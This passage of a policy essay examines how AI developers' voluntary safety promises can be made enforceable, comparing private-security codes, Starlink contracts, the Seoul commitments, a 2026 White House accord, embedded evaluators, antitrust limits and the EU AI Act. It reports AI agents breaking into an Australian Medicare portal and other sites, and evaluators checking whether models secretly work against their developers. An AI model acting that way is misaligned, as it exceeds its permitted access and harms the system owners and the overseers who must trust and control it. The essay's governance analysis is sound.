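| What the company promises | A service on agreed terms | Conduct that it chooses and words itself | Conduct that competitors promise to match |
| Who checks | The customer | The company, the press and any outsider it lets in | The other companies, or a body they set up |
| What follows a breach | Damages, termination, loss of future work | Bad publicity, sometimes a consumer-protection case | Expulsion, or the others stop complying |

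A single promise can take more than one of these forms. The fullest precedent for AI developers comes from private security companies, which published a pledge and then joined a body that checks whether they keep it. Some now have to be members to win government contracts.

### The private-security code

In September 2007 guards from the American company Blackwater, working for the US State Department, killed 17 Iraqi civilians at Nisour Square in Baghdad. Contractors were immune from Iraqi law, and it was unclear which American laws applied to them. An American jury convicted four of the guards in 2014, and President Trump pardoned them in 2020.

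Switzerland and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) began talks on private military and security companies in 2006. In September 2008, 17 states, including the United States, Britain, China and Iraq, completed *The Montreux Document* (ICRC, 2009). It restates the existing duties of the state that hires a security company, the state where the company works and the company's home state. It also recommends good practices to each, but creates no new obligations. The home state is normally where the company is registered, but if its main management is in another country, that country counts instead. By that test, the home state of an AI developer registered in Ireland and run from California would be the United States.

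Companies cannot join the Montreux Document, because it is about the responsibility of states. Sixty-one states and three international organisations now support it, according to the Swiss foreign ministry's page *The Montreux Document* (FDFA).

In November 2010, 58 private security companies signed the *International Code of Conduct for Private Security Service Providers* (ICoCA, 2021). As later amended, the code limits the use of force and detention and prohibits torture, human trafficking and forced labour. By September 2013 more than 700 companies had signed. Signing required little of them, because nobody was checking whether they complied. In 2012 a United Nations panel accused several security companies working in Somalia of involvement in deaths during training, and possibly in attacks on civilians. openDemocracy pointed out that at least one of the accused companies was a signatory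 to the code.

The International Code of Conduct Association (ICoCA) opened in Geneva in September 2013 to supervise the signatories. ICoCA's *Articles of Association* give governments, companies and civil society groups four seats each on its twelve-seat board. A decision normally takes eight votes, with at least two from each group, so the companies cannot outvote everyone else. The association certifies companies for three years at a time, collects their reports on their own performance and can send staff to inspect their work.

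Suppose a guard working for a member company beats a villager near a mine. The villager can complain to the association, whose staff will first refer him to a grievance procedure, often the company's own. If he objects that the procedure is unfair, they review it. The board may then recommend mediation or give the company a deadline to fix the problem. If the company refuses to cooperate, the board can suspend or expel it, but cannot order it to compensate the villager.

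ICoCA (2025) reported that by late 2025 the association had eight governments, 60 civil society groups and 177 companies as members. About four times as many companies had signed the code by 2013. Some of the signatories that did not join have probably merged or closed, but many evidently preferred a promise that nobody checked. Only 85 of the 177 member companies have full certification. Company membership has grown by nearly 18% a year since 2022.

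In 2025 the association received nine complaints against security companies and was following up seven concerns about compliance. It expelled no one. Its first field-based review took place in December 2024, at Barrick's North Mara gold mine in Tanzania, after United Nations experts had passed on allegations of human rights violations there. The reviewers found no credible evidence against the certified security company, but they had no remit to investigate the police who also worked at the mine.

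The lack of expulsions could mean that members behave well or that the association rarely looks closely. Its 2025 budget was about 1.9 million Swiss francs, or roughly 10,700 francs per company. That has to pay for inspections in some of the 106 territories where its members work, as well as everything else the association does.

### Why government purchasing gave the code force

The association cannot fine a company, but some of the company's customers can refuse to hire it. In 2013 the US State Department said it expected to require bidders for its next contract to protect American diplomats to be members, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *State Department to Incorporate International Code of Conduct*. That year the lawyer James Cockayne predicted that such conditions could turn a voluntary code into a market norm. The Centre's *Private security's new accountability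 regime?* includes a passage in which he wrote that companies must accept more accountability to gain more legitimacy.

Bidders must now supply a letter from the association confirming that they are members in good standing, and subcontractors that provide security must be members too. A company that depends on guarding embassies would therefore lose its main market if the association expelled it. The US government also has its own rules for security contractors. The federal regulations published online in the eCFR include procedures for reporting incidents, using force and removing companies or individual guards.

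The evidence that the purchasing rule worked is mixed. A case study on the ICoCA website reports that four earlier contractors, including DynCorp, did not get new contracts because they were not members. But it also reports that some of the companies hired later had not yet joined when they won their contracts. So the department seems to have applied its rule loosely at first, and the four may have lost for other reasons, such as price. Still, as the case study points out, several companies probably joined to meet the terms of contracts they had already won.

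Switzerland went further and passed a law. The British security company Aegis had set up an office there when the country had no federal rules for such companies, and the resulting debate helped bring about the law, as Swiss officials recall in *The Montreux Document is more relevant today* (FDFA). The government now applies the Montreux good practices through that law, according to *Private military and security companies* (FDFA, 2026).

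The political scientist Elke Krahmann has pointed out that self-regulation in this industry assumes that buyers will choose companies that sign up. The Russian Wagner Group fought for the governments of Mali and the Central African Republic, which did not ask it to join any code. Fifteen years after Montreux, Rousseau argued in *Private military and security companies need to be held accountable* that the industry still needed more oversight.

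A government could likewise buy AI only from developers that admit outside inspectors. The threat of losing government business would be weaker here, because the leading developers sell mostly to private customers, and Anthropic has shown that it would rather lose Pentagon business than accept terms it dislikes. The condition would put more pressure on developers if banks, hospitals and cloud companies also included it in their contracts.

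### Starlink in Ukraine

A contract can also settle who decides in a crisis. Two days after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, a Ukrainian minister asked Elon Musk on Twitter for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Musk replied about ten hours later that it was on. SpaceX, the American and Polish governments and others shared the cost of the terminals. Ukraine's army came to depend on them, but SpaceX still decided where the service worked and what its customers could use it for.

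SpaceX used that freedom several times. In the best-known case, in September 2022, Musk refused to extend coverage for an attack on the Russian fleet in Crimea. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had ordered the service switched off there, then corrected himself because it had never been on. Musk later said he would have obeyed an order from the American president to turn it on. Reuters reported in 2025 that he had also ordered a shutdown around Kherson during a Ukrainian advance, but SpaceX called the report inaccurate. In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control drones, and that no agreement covered such use.

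In September 2022 SpaceX also told the Pentagon in a letter that it could not go on paying for the service, which it expected to cost almost $400 million over the next year. After the letter leaked, Musk said he would keep paying anyway.

The Pentagon announced its own contract for Starlink in Ukraine in June 2023 but kept the terms secret. According to the New York Times, the contract paid for 400 to 500 new terminals and let the Pentagon decide where they would work. SpaceX could therefore no longer decide in the middle of a battle whether to provide coverage for those terminals. Ukraine had more than 42,000 terminals at the time, so the contract covered only about 1% of them.

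The contract passed that decision to Washington, which did not always help Kyiv. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Starlink if Ukraine refused a minerals deal. Musk denied the report. But a country that relies on another government's contract with a company depends on the goodwill of both the government and the company.

A defence ministry that buys AI would face the same question if the developer wanted to withdraw its model during a war. The contract could specify who decides, how much notice the developer must give and whether the ministry may keep using the model in the meantime. Both sides will find it easier to agree on these terms before they need them.

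### The Seoul commitments

Most safety promises by AI developers are pledges, with no customer to enforce them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four joined later. The first signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developer Zhipu.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to describe the severe risks the company would test for and the level at which a risk would become intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. But the companies set the levels themselves, and the agreement did not provide for an inspector or penalties.

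Most of the leading companies met the deadline. Musk's company xAI published a draft that applied only to future models, promised a final version within three months and delivered it three months late. By the end of 2025, METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, counted published frameworks from twelve of the twenty companies, but not from Zhipu.

Companies found it harder to keep the commitments when they released models. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety information about three weeks later. That August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promise to be open about testing. Google said it was keeping its commitments. The wording of the commitments was loose enough for both sides to make a case, and nobody was responsible for settling the dispute.

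The most important promise, to give up a model if its risk exceeds the company's own limit, remains untested because no company has announced doing so. Some companies have since weakened it. In April 2025, OpenAI changed its framework so that it may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Even before Seoul, Anthropic had made the clearest promise of this kind. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, it promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards had not kept up. A revision that took effect on 24 February 2026 replaced that promise with published plans for improving safety and regular risk reports. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, argued that it made little sense for Anthropic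 to stop alone while others raced ahead.

Kaplan's argument is reasonable, since a one-sided pause might only have changed which company built the dangerous model first. But it applied just as much in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. The new version is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which have no exception for a company whose rivals are catching up.

Anthropic could make the change alone because its promise wasn't made to anyone in particular. If the same words had been in a contract with the British government, the company would have needed the government's consent or faced a claim for breach.

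Anthropic also judges when its own thresholds apply. A METR study published in November, based on Anthropic's internal data and staff interviews, concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not write the study, thinks Anthropic has crossed its policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research. Her comment appears in thezvi's newsletter article *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic allowed METR to do the study but redacted much of it, including some of the findings on risk.

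Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the redacted details would have shown competitors how to go faster. He also promised a report on where Anthropic stands in relation to its own policy.

### The White House Accord

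On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed a one-page accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Each company agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) describes in detail.

Suppose a developer's model gets into another company's network during training. The first layer is the developer's own monitoring, which should prevent the intrusion or at least detect it. The second is an internal team that checks whether the monitoring worked and fixes any fault. The third is an outside auditor or evaluator, who makes a separate assessment. The fourth is a committee of independent directors, which receives reports from the internal team and the outside assessor and makes sure the company deals with the problem.

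All of those reports stay inside the company, and none of the four layers requires it to tell the government, the public or the owner of the network. The accord doesn't set up a common auditor or a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so one developer could choose a much less demanding test than another. The signatories are to meet regularly and agree on standards.

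The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and it has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". He also described the approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In December, the White House announced deadlines for hiring auditors and reviewing compliance, which at least give outsiders dates to check.

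Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which own much of the world's AI compute and rent it to developers, did not sign the accord, and neither did any foreign company. Even if every signatory complied, a developer outside the accord could still rent chips and carry on. But the signatories do include nearly all the American companies at the frontier, which an international agreement would have to reach first.

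### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered to let them work inside the company with about the same access as an employee, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators could watch a training run, read incident reports and ask staff the reasons for their decisions.

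Anthropic's first choice was the consultancy Accenture, as Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a developer they do other significant business with. Accenture's assessment may still be useful, but its staff have a commercial reason to avoid a quarrel with Anthropic.

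METR looks more independent. By mid-October Anthropic had agreed to give six METR researchers employee-level access. Jacob Krell, a security specialist quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, doubted that six people could audit a leading AI developer. He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and he expected METR's researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

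OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo's terms are the most detailed of those made public. Six of its people will spend four months looking for signs that OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but may not ask them to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report that.

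That last rule is good because readers will at least know that something is missing. But Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz still welcomes the agreements and considers the four evaluators well chosen.

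Evaluators also depend on employees who feel free to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Either way, remaining staff may now be more careful about what they tell Apollo.

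A foreign government would want to know who chooses the evaluators, who pays them and who can end their access. For now, the developer usually does all three. An evaluator paid by several governments on a fixed-term contract would be much harder to remove after an unfavorable report.

### When breaking a promise is illegal

A company that breaks a voluntary promise may also be breaking consumer-protection law. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. No law required Facebook to publish its privacy promises, but the FTC accused it of breaking them and put it under a 20-year order in 2012. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

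The Facebook case also shows how slow this route is. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first offence and can only get an order against it. Large penalties come if the company breaks the order, and Facebook's penalty came seven years after its order.

Most cases would depend on the wording of the AI pledge. If a developer advertised that outside experts test every model before release, and then released one they had not tested, the FTC would have a strong case. A promise to pause if risks become "unacceptable" is much harder to enforce, because the company can say it judged them acceptable. Anthropic announced its new policy, so customers who bought its services later could hardly claim that the old one had misled them.

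European law is more explicit. Under a 2005 directive, a trader that claims to follow a code of conduct may be misleading consumers if it breaks a commitment in the code. The commitment must be firm and verifiable rather than an aspiration, and the breach must be likely to affect what people buy. A promise to develop AI responsibly would not qualify, but a promise to appoint an independent auditor by a certain date probably would.

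The FTC has opened an industry-wide investigation of AI developers. Investors may also put pressure on companies, because Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and they could sue over false statements about its safeguards. But these laws also discourage companies from making precise pledges, since a vague pledge, or none at all, carries less legal risk.

A foreign state gets little from these remedies. It can complain to the FTC but cannot make it act, and the remedies protect customers and investors. If a developer broke a promise to limit a model's ability to attack power grids, the country whose grid was at risk might not be a customer.

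### The antitrust obstacle to slowing down together

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei also called for developers to coordinate the pace of their work, and Altman agreed that they needed to. Such a pact would address Kaplan's objection to stopping alone, but it might be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 bars American companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement between competitors to produce less is a classic example.

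Suppose three developers agreed not to train larger models for six months. Their customers could argue that competition would have brought them better models sooner. If a court found that the delay had cost customers $1 billion, the law would triple the damages to $3 billion, and any one of the developers might have to pay the whole amount.

Good intentions would not be much of a defence. An American association of engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, because antitrust law does not allow competitors to defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is unreasonable.

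Two cases against carmakers are closer to an agreement to slow AI development. In 1969 American carmakers settled a government case that accused them of agreeing to hold back pollution-control devices. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. A court might see a pause in AI differently, because it would be meant to protect people, whereas the carmakers' agreements were bad for public health. But the cases show that competitors can break the law by agreeing to slow a technology down, even if they never discuss prices.

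Narrower pacts are safer. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, announced an agreement in March 2025 under which its members share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Sharing this information helps each member without limiting what it sells. The meetings on standards under the White House Accord should also be fairly safe as long as they deal with testing, but less so if the companies start to discuss release dates.

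There are several ways round the obstacle, and most of them need the government:

- The companies could describe their plan to the US Justice Department and ask whether it would sue. A favourable letter would reassure them, but it would not stop customers or state governments from suing.
- The government could sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, the law that the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic. Participants get a defence against antitrust claims if they follow its procedures, as medical suppliers did during the Covid-19 pandemic.
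- Congress could pass an exemption. In 1990 it gave American broadcasters three years to agree on guidelines about violence on television.
- The government could order each developer to slow down. The developers would then not need an agreement with each other, and American law generally allows competitors to lobby together for such an order.

Of the first three options, an exemption from Congress would be the most secure because it could cover private lawsuits, but it would probably take the longest. The Defense Production Act looks like the best compromise between speed and protection, but it would require the administration to sponsor a slowdown after promising not to stifle AI.

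Developers could also make separate pledges and hope that others follow. Altman matched Amodei's offer on evaluators within hours. Copying a competitor's policy is normally legal if each company decides for itself, but a public offer to slow down if a named rival does the same would be legally riskier. In 2006 the FTC acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, because its chief executive had used a call with analysts to propose terms to its only major competitor.

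An American exemption would not protect the companies in Europe, where the competition rules specifically mention agreements that limit technical development. It would also not affect Chinese developers. If they are about half a year behind, a six-month pause by the American companies could erase the lead, so the companies would probably want their government to get a concession from Beijing first.

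### Should companies have a seat at the table?

Altman and Amodei briefed the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 under a rule that lets it invite anyone it considers competent to provide information. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, had briefed the Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023. None of the three could vote or bind anyone, but diplomats heard about the risks directly from people who run the companies and could put questions to them through their own governments.

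AI companies already decide how much danger the rest of the world accepts every time they train a model, and a promise to outsiders would at least limit their choices. Some people would still object to going any further, because nobody elected Altman or Amodei and a board that answers mainly to investors should not make that decision. Whether such agreements are acceptable depends on who else takes part. Governments and civil society groups hold two-thirds of the seats on the private-security association's board, while the AI companies write the standards themselves under the White House Accord.

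Companies may also favour rules that hurt their rivals more than themselves. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A standard that required spending on that scale would keep most newcomers out of the market. Negotiators can reduce this risk by applying the strict duties only above a high compute threshold and by getting advice from outside the industry. They can also ask whether a proposal would delay the company's own next model. A developer that offers to delay its own product is more believable than one that only wants limits on open-weight models.

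Companies can also withdraw easily from agreements like these. States can leave treaties too, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But that treaty requires three months' notice and a statement of reasons, whereas a developer can change a policy on its website in an afternoon. To give other parties time to respond, developers could promise in their contracts with governments to give notice, for example 90 days, before they weaken a safety policy. A determined company could still leave.

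Governments still have good reasons to deal with the companies. METR could study the pace of research at Anthropic only because Anthropic gave it access, and no ministry has comparable information. The companies can also move quickly. OpenAI signed its agreements with evaluators 65 days after Altman's promise. After the United States ratified the chemical weapons treaty, international inspectors took about three years to reach ordinary American chemical plants.

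Governments can also turn a company's promise into law once they have seen how it works, as Switzerland did with security companies. The signatories of the White House Accord acknowledged that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress codified these steps, other countries could ask the United States to answer for the companies' compliance, which they cannot do while the accord is voluntary.

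## Countries that host no leading AI developer

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records, and Australian ministers called the impact minor.

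OpenAI had not released the model behind the agent, so the model had no customers in Australia. The Australian government could complain to OpenAI, ask the US government to deal with the problem, or join other governments in the same position. But nobody in the Australian government knew about the break-in, so at first only OpenAI could report it.

### Ninety-two days

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament in November.

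| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the break-in by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare | 29 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials have heard | 9 |

OpenAI found the break-in only because it was reviewing old training and test runs after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July. It sent its email at 2.42am to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where a cybersecurity team noticed it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told the public about the break-in on 24 September.

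Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. The company confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Kwon said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted more facts, and agreed that the Medicare break-in might never have come to light without the company's email. He said OpenAI had not gone to ministers because its staff saw the matter as technical and wanted to speak to their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

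OpenAI could have warned Australia most quickly by calling its national cybersecurity officials as soon as it recorded the break-in, which would have saved up to 38 days. The US government could have passed on a warning within hours, since the two countries' intelligence services work closely together, but OpenAI would have had to tell the US government first, and no federal law appears to have required that.

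Direct contact with OpenAI's leadership did not get Australia a prompt warning. Its deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met Sam Altman in California in early September, weeks after OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in, but the government received no formal notice for about another week. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the break-in when they met. After OpenAI changed its procedures, it alerted the state of New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours.

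On 10 November Albanese said Australia would require AI companies to report such incidents and would create a regulator that could penalise them. OpenAI and Anthropic had both told parliament they would welcome a reporting law and acknowledged that disclosure was currently voluntary, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. This protection is sensible because a company that expects a large fine has a reason not to disclose an incident only it knows about. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

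### What a buyer can demand

A country with no leading AI developer of its own can still set conditions on what companies sell there, and a company that values the market may accept them. An Australian law, for example, can apply to OpenAI because OpenAI does business in Australia.

In 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country at the end of March. The service returned four weeks later with clearer privacy notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. These changes were easy for OpenAI to make, and Italy would probably have had much more trouble getting it to delay its next model.

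The European Union's AI Act uses the same leverage on a larger scale. It applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company has its headquarters. Every such company must keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The developers of the most powerful models must also:

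- test them for risks of large-scale harm, and reduce those risks;
- protect the models against theft and attack; and
- report serious incidents without undue delay.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this second group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training above a tenth of that level, so the EU allows models that the treaty would forbid, but puts duties on their developers.

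A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, saying the code went further than the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act, but they have to show in some other way that they comply.

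The code gives a developer five days to make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model. If that deadline had applied to the Medicare break-in, OpenAI would have had to report by 17 August at the latest, 24 days before it emailed Services Australia. But the report would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels, which had no duty to pass it on to Canberra. OpenAI might also have argued that reading some statistics files was not a serious breach.

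### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and restrict a model's sale. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum fine would be €900 million.

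The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which is less likely because it was a Saturday. In one set of requests, the Office asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. In another, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data.

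On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their agents' break-ins, asking how many there had been and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the companies had been filing reports but the Commission still had no overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and she thought the companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

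The European Commission has still done better than the Australian government. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their July incidents before the public heard of them, officials said in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission could not yet fine companies, although they knew it soon could. But OpenAI filed no formal report on a later security incident involving RubyGems, a library of software packages, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Act does not say clearly how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

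Lawyers also dispute whether the EU AI Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). A Commission official quoted in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* (Punto Informatico) accepted that the Act does not apply during testing, but said it does once a model escapes and affects the EU market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Bastians and Herbosch 2026) concludes that OpenAI was required to report the attack on Hugging Face, but that developers may not have to report future incidents.

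For countries without developers, the main weakness of market access as leverage is that product rules take effect only when a company starts selling. The agent in the Medicare portal ran on a model that OpenAI was not selling. Australia's proposed regulator would oversee development as well as deployment, so its remit would formally cover such models. But most development happens in the United States, where Australian officials cannot inspect anything without permission.

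By late November the Commission was still gathering information from the companies. Campaign groups were urging EU leaders to make sure the Commission went on to evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal from the market (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### Pooling markets

Few countries have a market as large as the EU's. In October 2026 Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr proposed combining the markets of middle powers such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises the plan. A developer could sell in any of these markets only if it tested its models before release and let independent auditors check them. The governments would also share testing facilities and an incident-reporting system, and agree on their demands before a summit in Geneva in June 2027.

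Suppose a developer makes a profit of $200 million a year in each of ten countries, and that the tests would cost it $500 million a year in staff, audits and delayed sales. A country that demanded the tests alone would fail, because the developer would save money by leaving. Three countries acting together would be worth $600 million, so the developer should accept. In general it should accept if

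*nπ* > *c*,

where *n* is the number of countries, *π* the profit in each and *c* the cost of meeting their demands. The countries have to agree on a single test for this to work. If each of the ten insisted on its own, at $500 million apiece, the developer would face a bill of $5 billion for markets worth $2 billion.

A stricter demand requires a larger pool of countries. If the rules cost the developer $1.5 billion, at least eight of the ten countries would have to take part. If all ten joined and three then dropped out, the remaining seven would be worth only $1.4 billion to the developer, and it would do better to leave. Anyone who wanted to break up the pool would need to win over only three governments.

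Political support for international oversight of frontier AI has widened. On 21 September the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published a call for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared incident reports. It also asked UN members to consider a new institution to set standards and verify compliance. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, the 22 initial endorsers included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore, South Africa and the European Commission, but not those of the United States, China, Britain or France. More than 30 political leaders had signed by the time LaForge and Orr wrote, though the call doesn't commit any of them to closing a market.

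### When companies leave and Washington retaliates

Companies sometimes withhold a product. In February 2021 Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week because of a bill that would have made it pay publishers. The government amended the bill and Facebook restored the news. Canada passed a similar law in 2023, and Facebook's parent company, Meta, has blocked news there since that August. Google instead agreed to pay C$100 million a year. News brought Meta little money, so it lost little by blocking it, whereas Google's search engine would have been much less useful without news.

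A leading AI developer would find it harder to give up Japan, India and the EU all at once, because it needs a lot of revenue to pay for its data centres. But it could do something less drastic, such as releasing new models there six months late or selling only weaker ones. Meta held back some of its Llama models from the EU in 2024, blaming unpredictable regulation. A delay would hurt local businesses that compete with American ones, and they would complain to their own governments.

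It could also leave those countries less safe. Attackers elsewhere could use a new model against their hospitals and electricity companies, which might not be able to use it to find flaws in their own software. The pool's members would probably have to let their security agencies use models that the public could not.

US retaliation may be a greater risk than withdrawal by the companies. Canada planned a 3% tax on the digital revenue of large technology companies, most of them American. President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax on 27 June 2025, and Canada dropped it two days later. Canada was in a weak position because it sends about three-quarters of its exports to the United States. The EU is less dependent, but Trump has threatened it too. After the European Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google in July 2026, he said the EU would pay "a very big price" (Soares,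 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission nevertheless sent its first requests under the AI Act a month later.

A pool would spread the harm from retaliation only if its members agreed to share it. Otherwise Washington could threaten the most exposed members one at a time. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates backed the September call and two months later signed the American declaration on supply chains, so Washington already has something to offer them or withhold. The EU has had a law since 2023 that lets it respond jointly when a foreign government puts economic pressure on one member. Members of the pool would need to make a similar promise, and Japan and South Korea, which rely on American troops, might hesitate.

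Trump also rejected global controls on AI in his September speech to the UN, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*. The Democrats have since won both houses of Congress, and the Financial Times reports that Brussels hopes this will make a global agreement easier. But Congress cannot easily stop a president from threatening tariffs, so their win may help more with American law than with preventing retaliation.

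Forethought, a research organisation, sees access to the most advanced models as middle powers' best way to stay economically and militarily relevant, and wants them to insist on the same commercial terms that American companies get. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, advises them to sign data-centre contracts directly with AI companies, because agreements with Washington are volatile. According to *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, companies that had invested abroad would lobby for exceptions if the US government later tried to cut off foreign customers.

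AI companies would have an interest in arguing such a country's case in Washington, and Nvidia's success in changing American policy on chip sales to China suggests that such lobbying can work. But a country that relies on a developer to lobby for it will find it awkward to threaten the same developer with exclusion. The country could instead put safety conditions in the data-centre contract. For example, Australia could offer land and electricity in return for a promise to report incidents within 48 hours. Such a condition is easier to get before the company has built anything else nearby and while several countries are still competing for the data centre, though competition also tempts each of them to ask for less.

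### Certifying states instead of companies

Market access need not be a matter of one government judging one company. Trager, Harack and colleagues, in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), proposed an International AI Organisation that would certify states. It would work as follows:

1. The organisation sets minimum standards for how a state must regulate its AI developers.
2. Its auditors examine whether a state has the necessary laws and enforces them. They do not certify companies or models.
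3. Member states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states.
4. They can also stop exporting AI chips and other specialised inputs to those states.

The organisation could certify only states that enforce the two trade bans. A state that kept trading with uncertified countries would then lose its own certificate, which would discourage members from leaving enforcement to others.

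The proposal draws on aviation regulation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how governments supervise their airlines, and individual governments decide how to respond to poor supervision. In May 2021 the US aviation regulator downgraded Mexico's rating after judging that its supervision fell short of international standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones, however safe their aircraft were. Mexico changed its law and regained its rating in September 2023.

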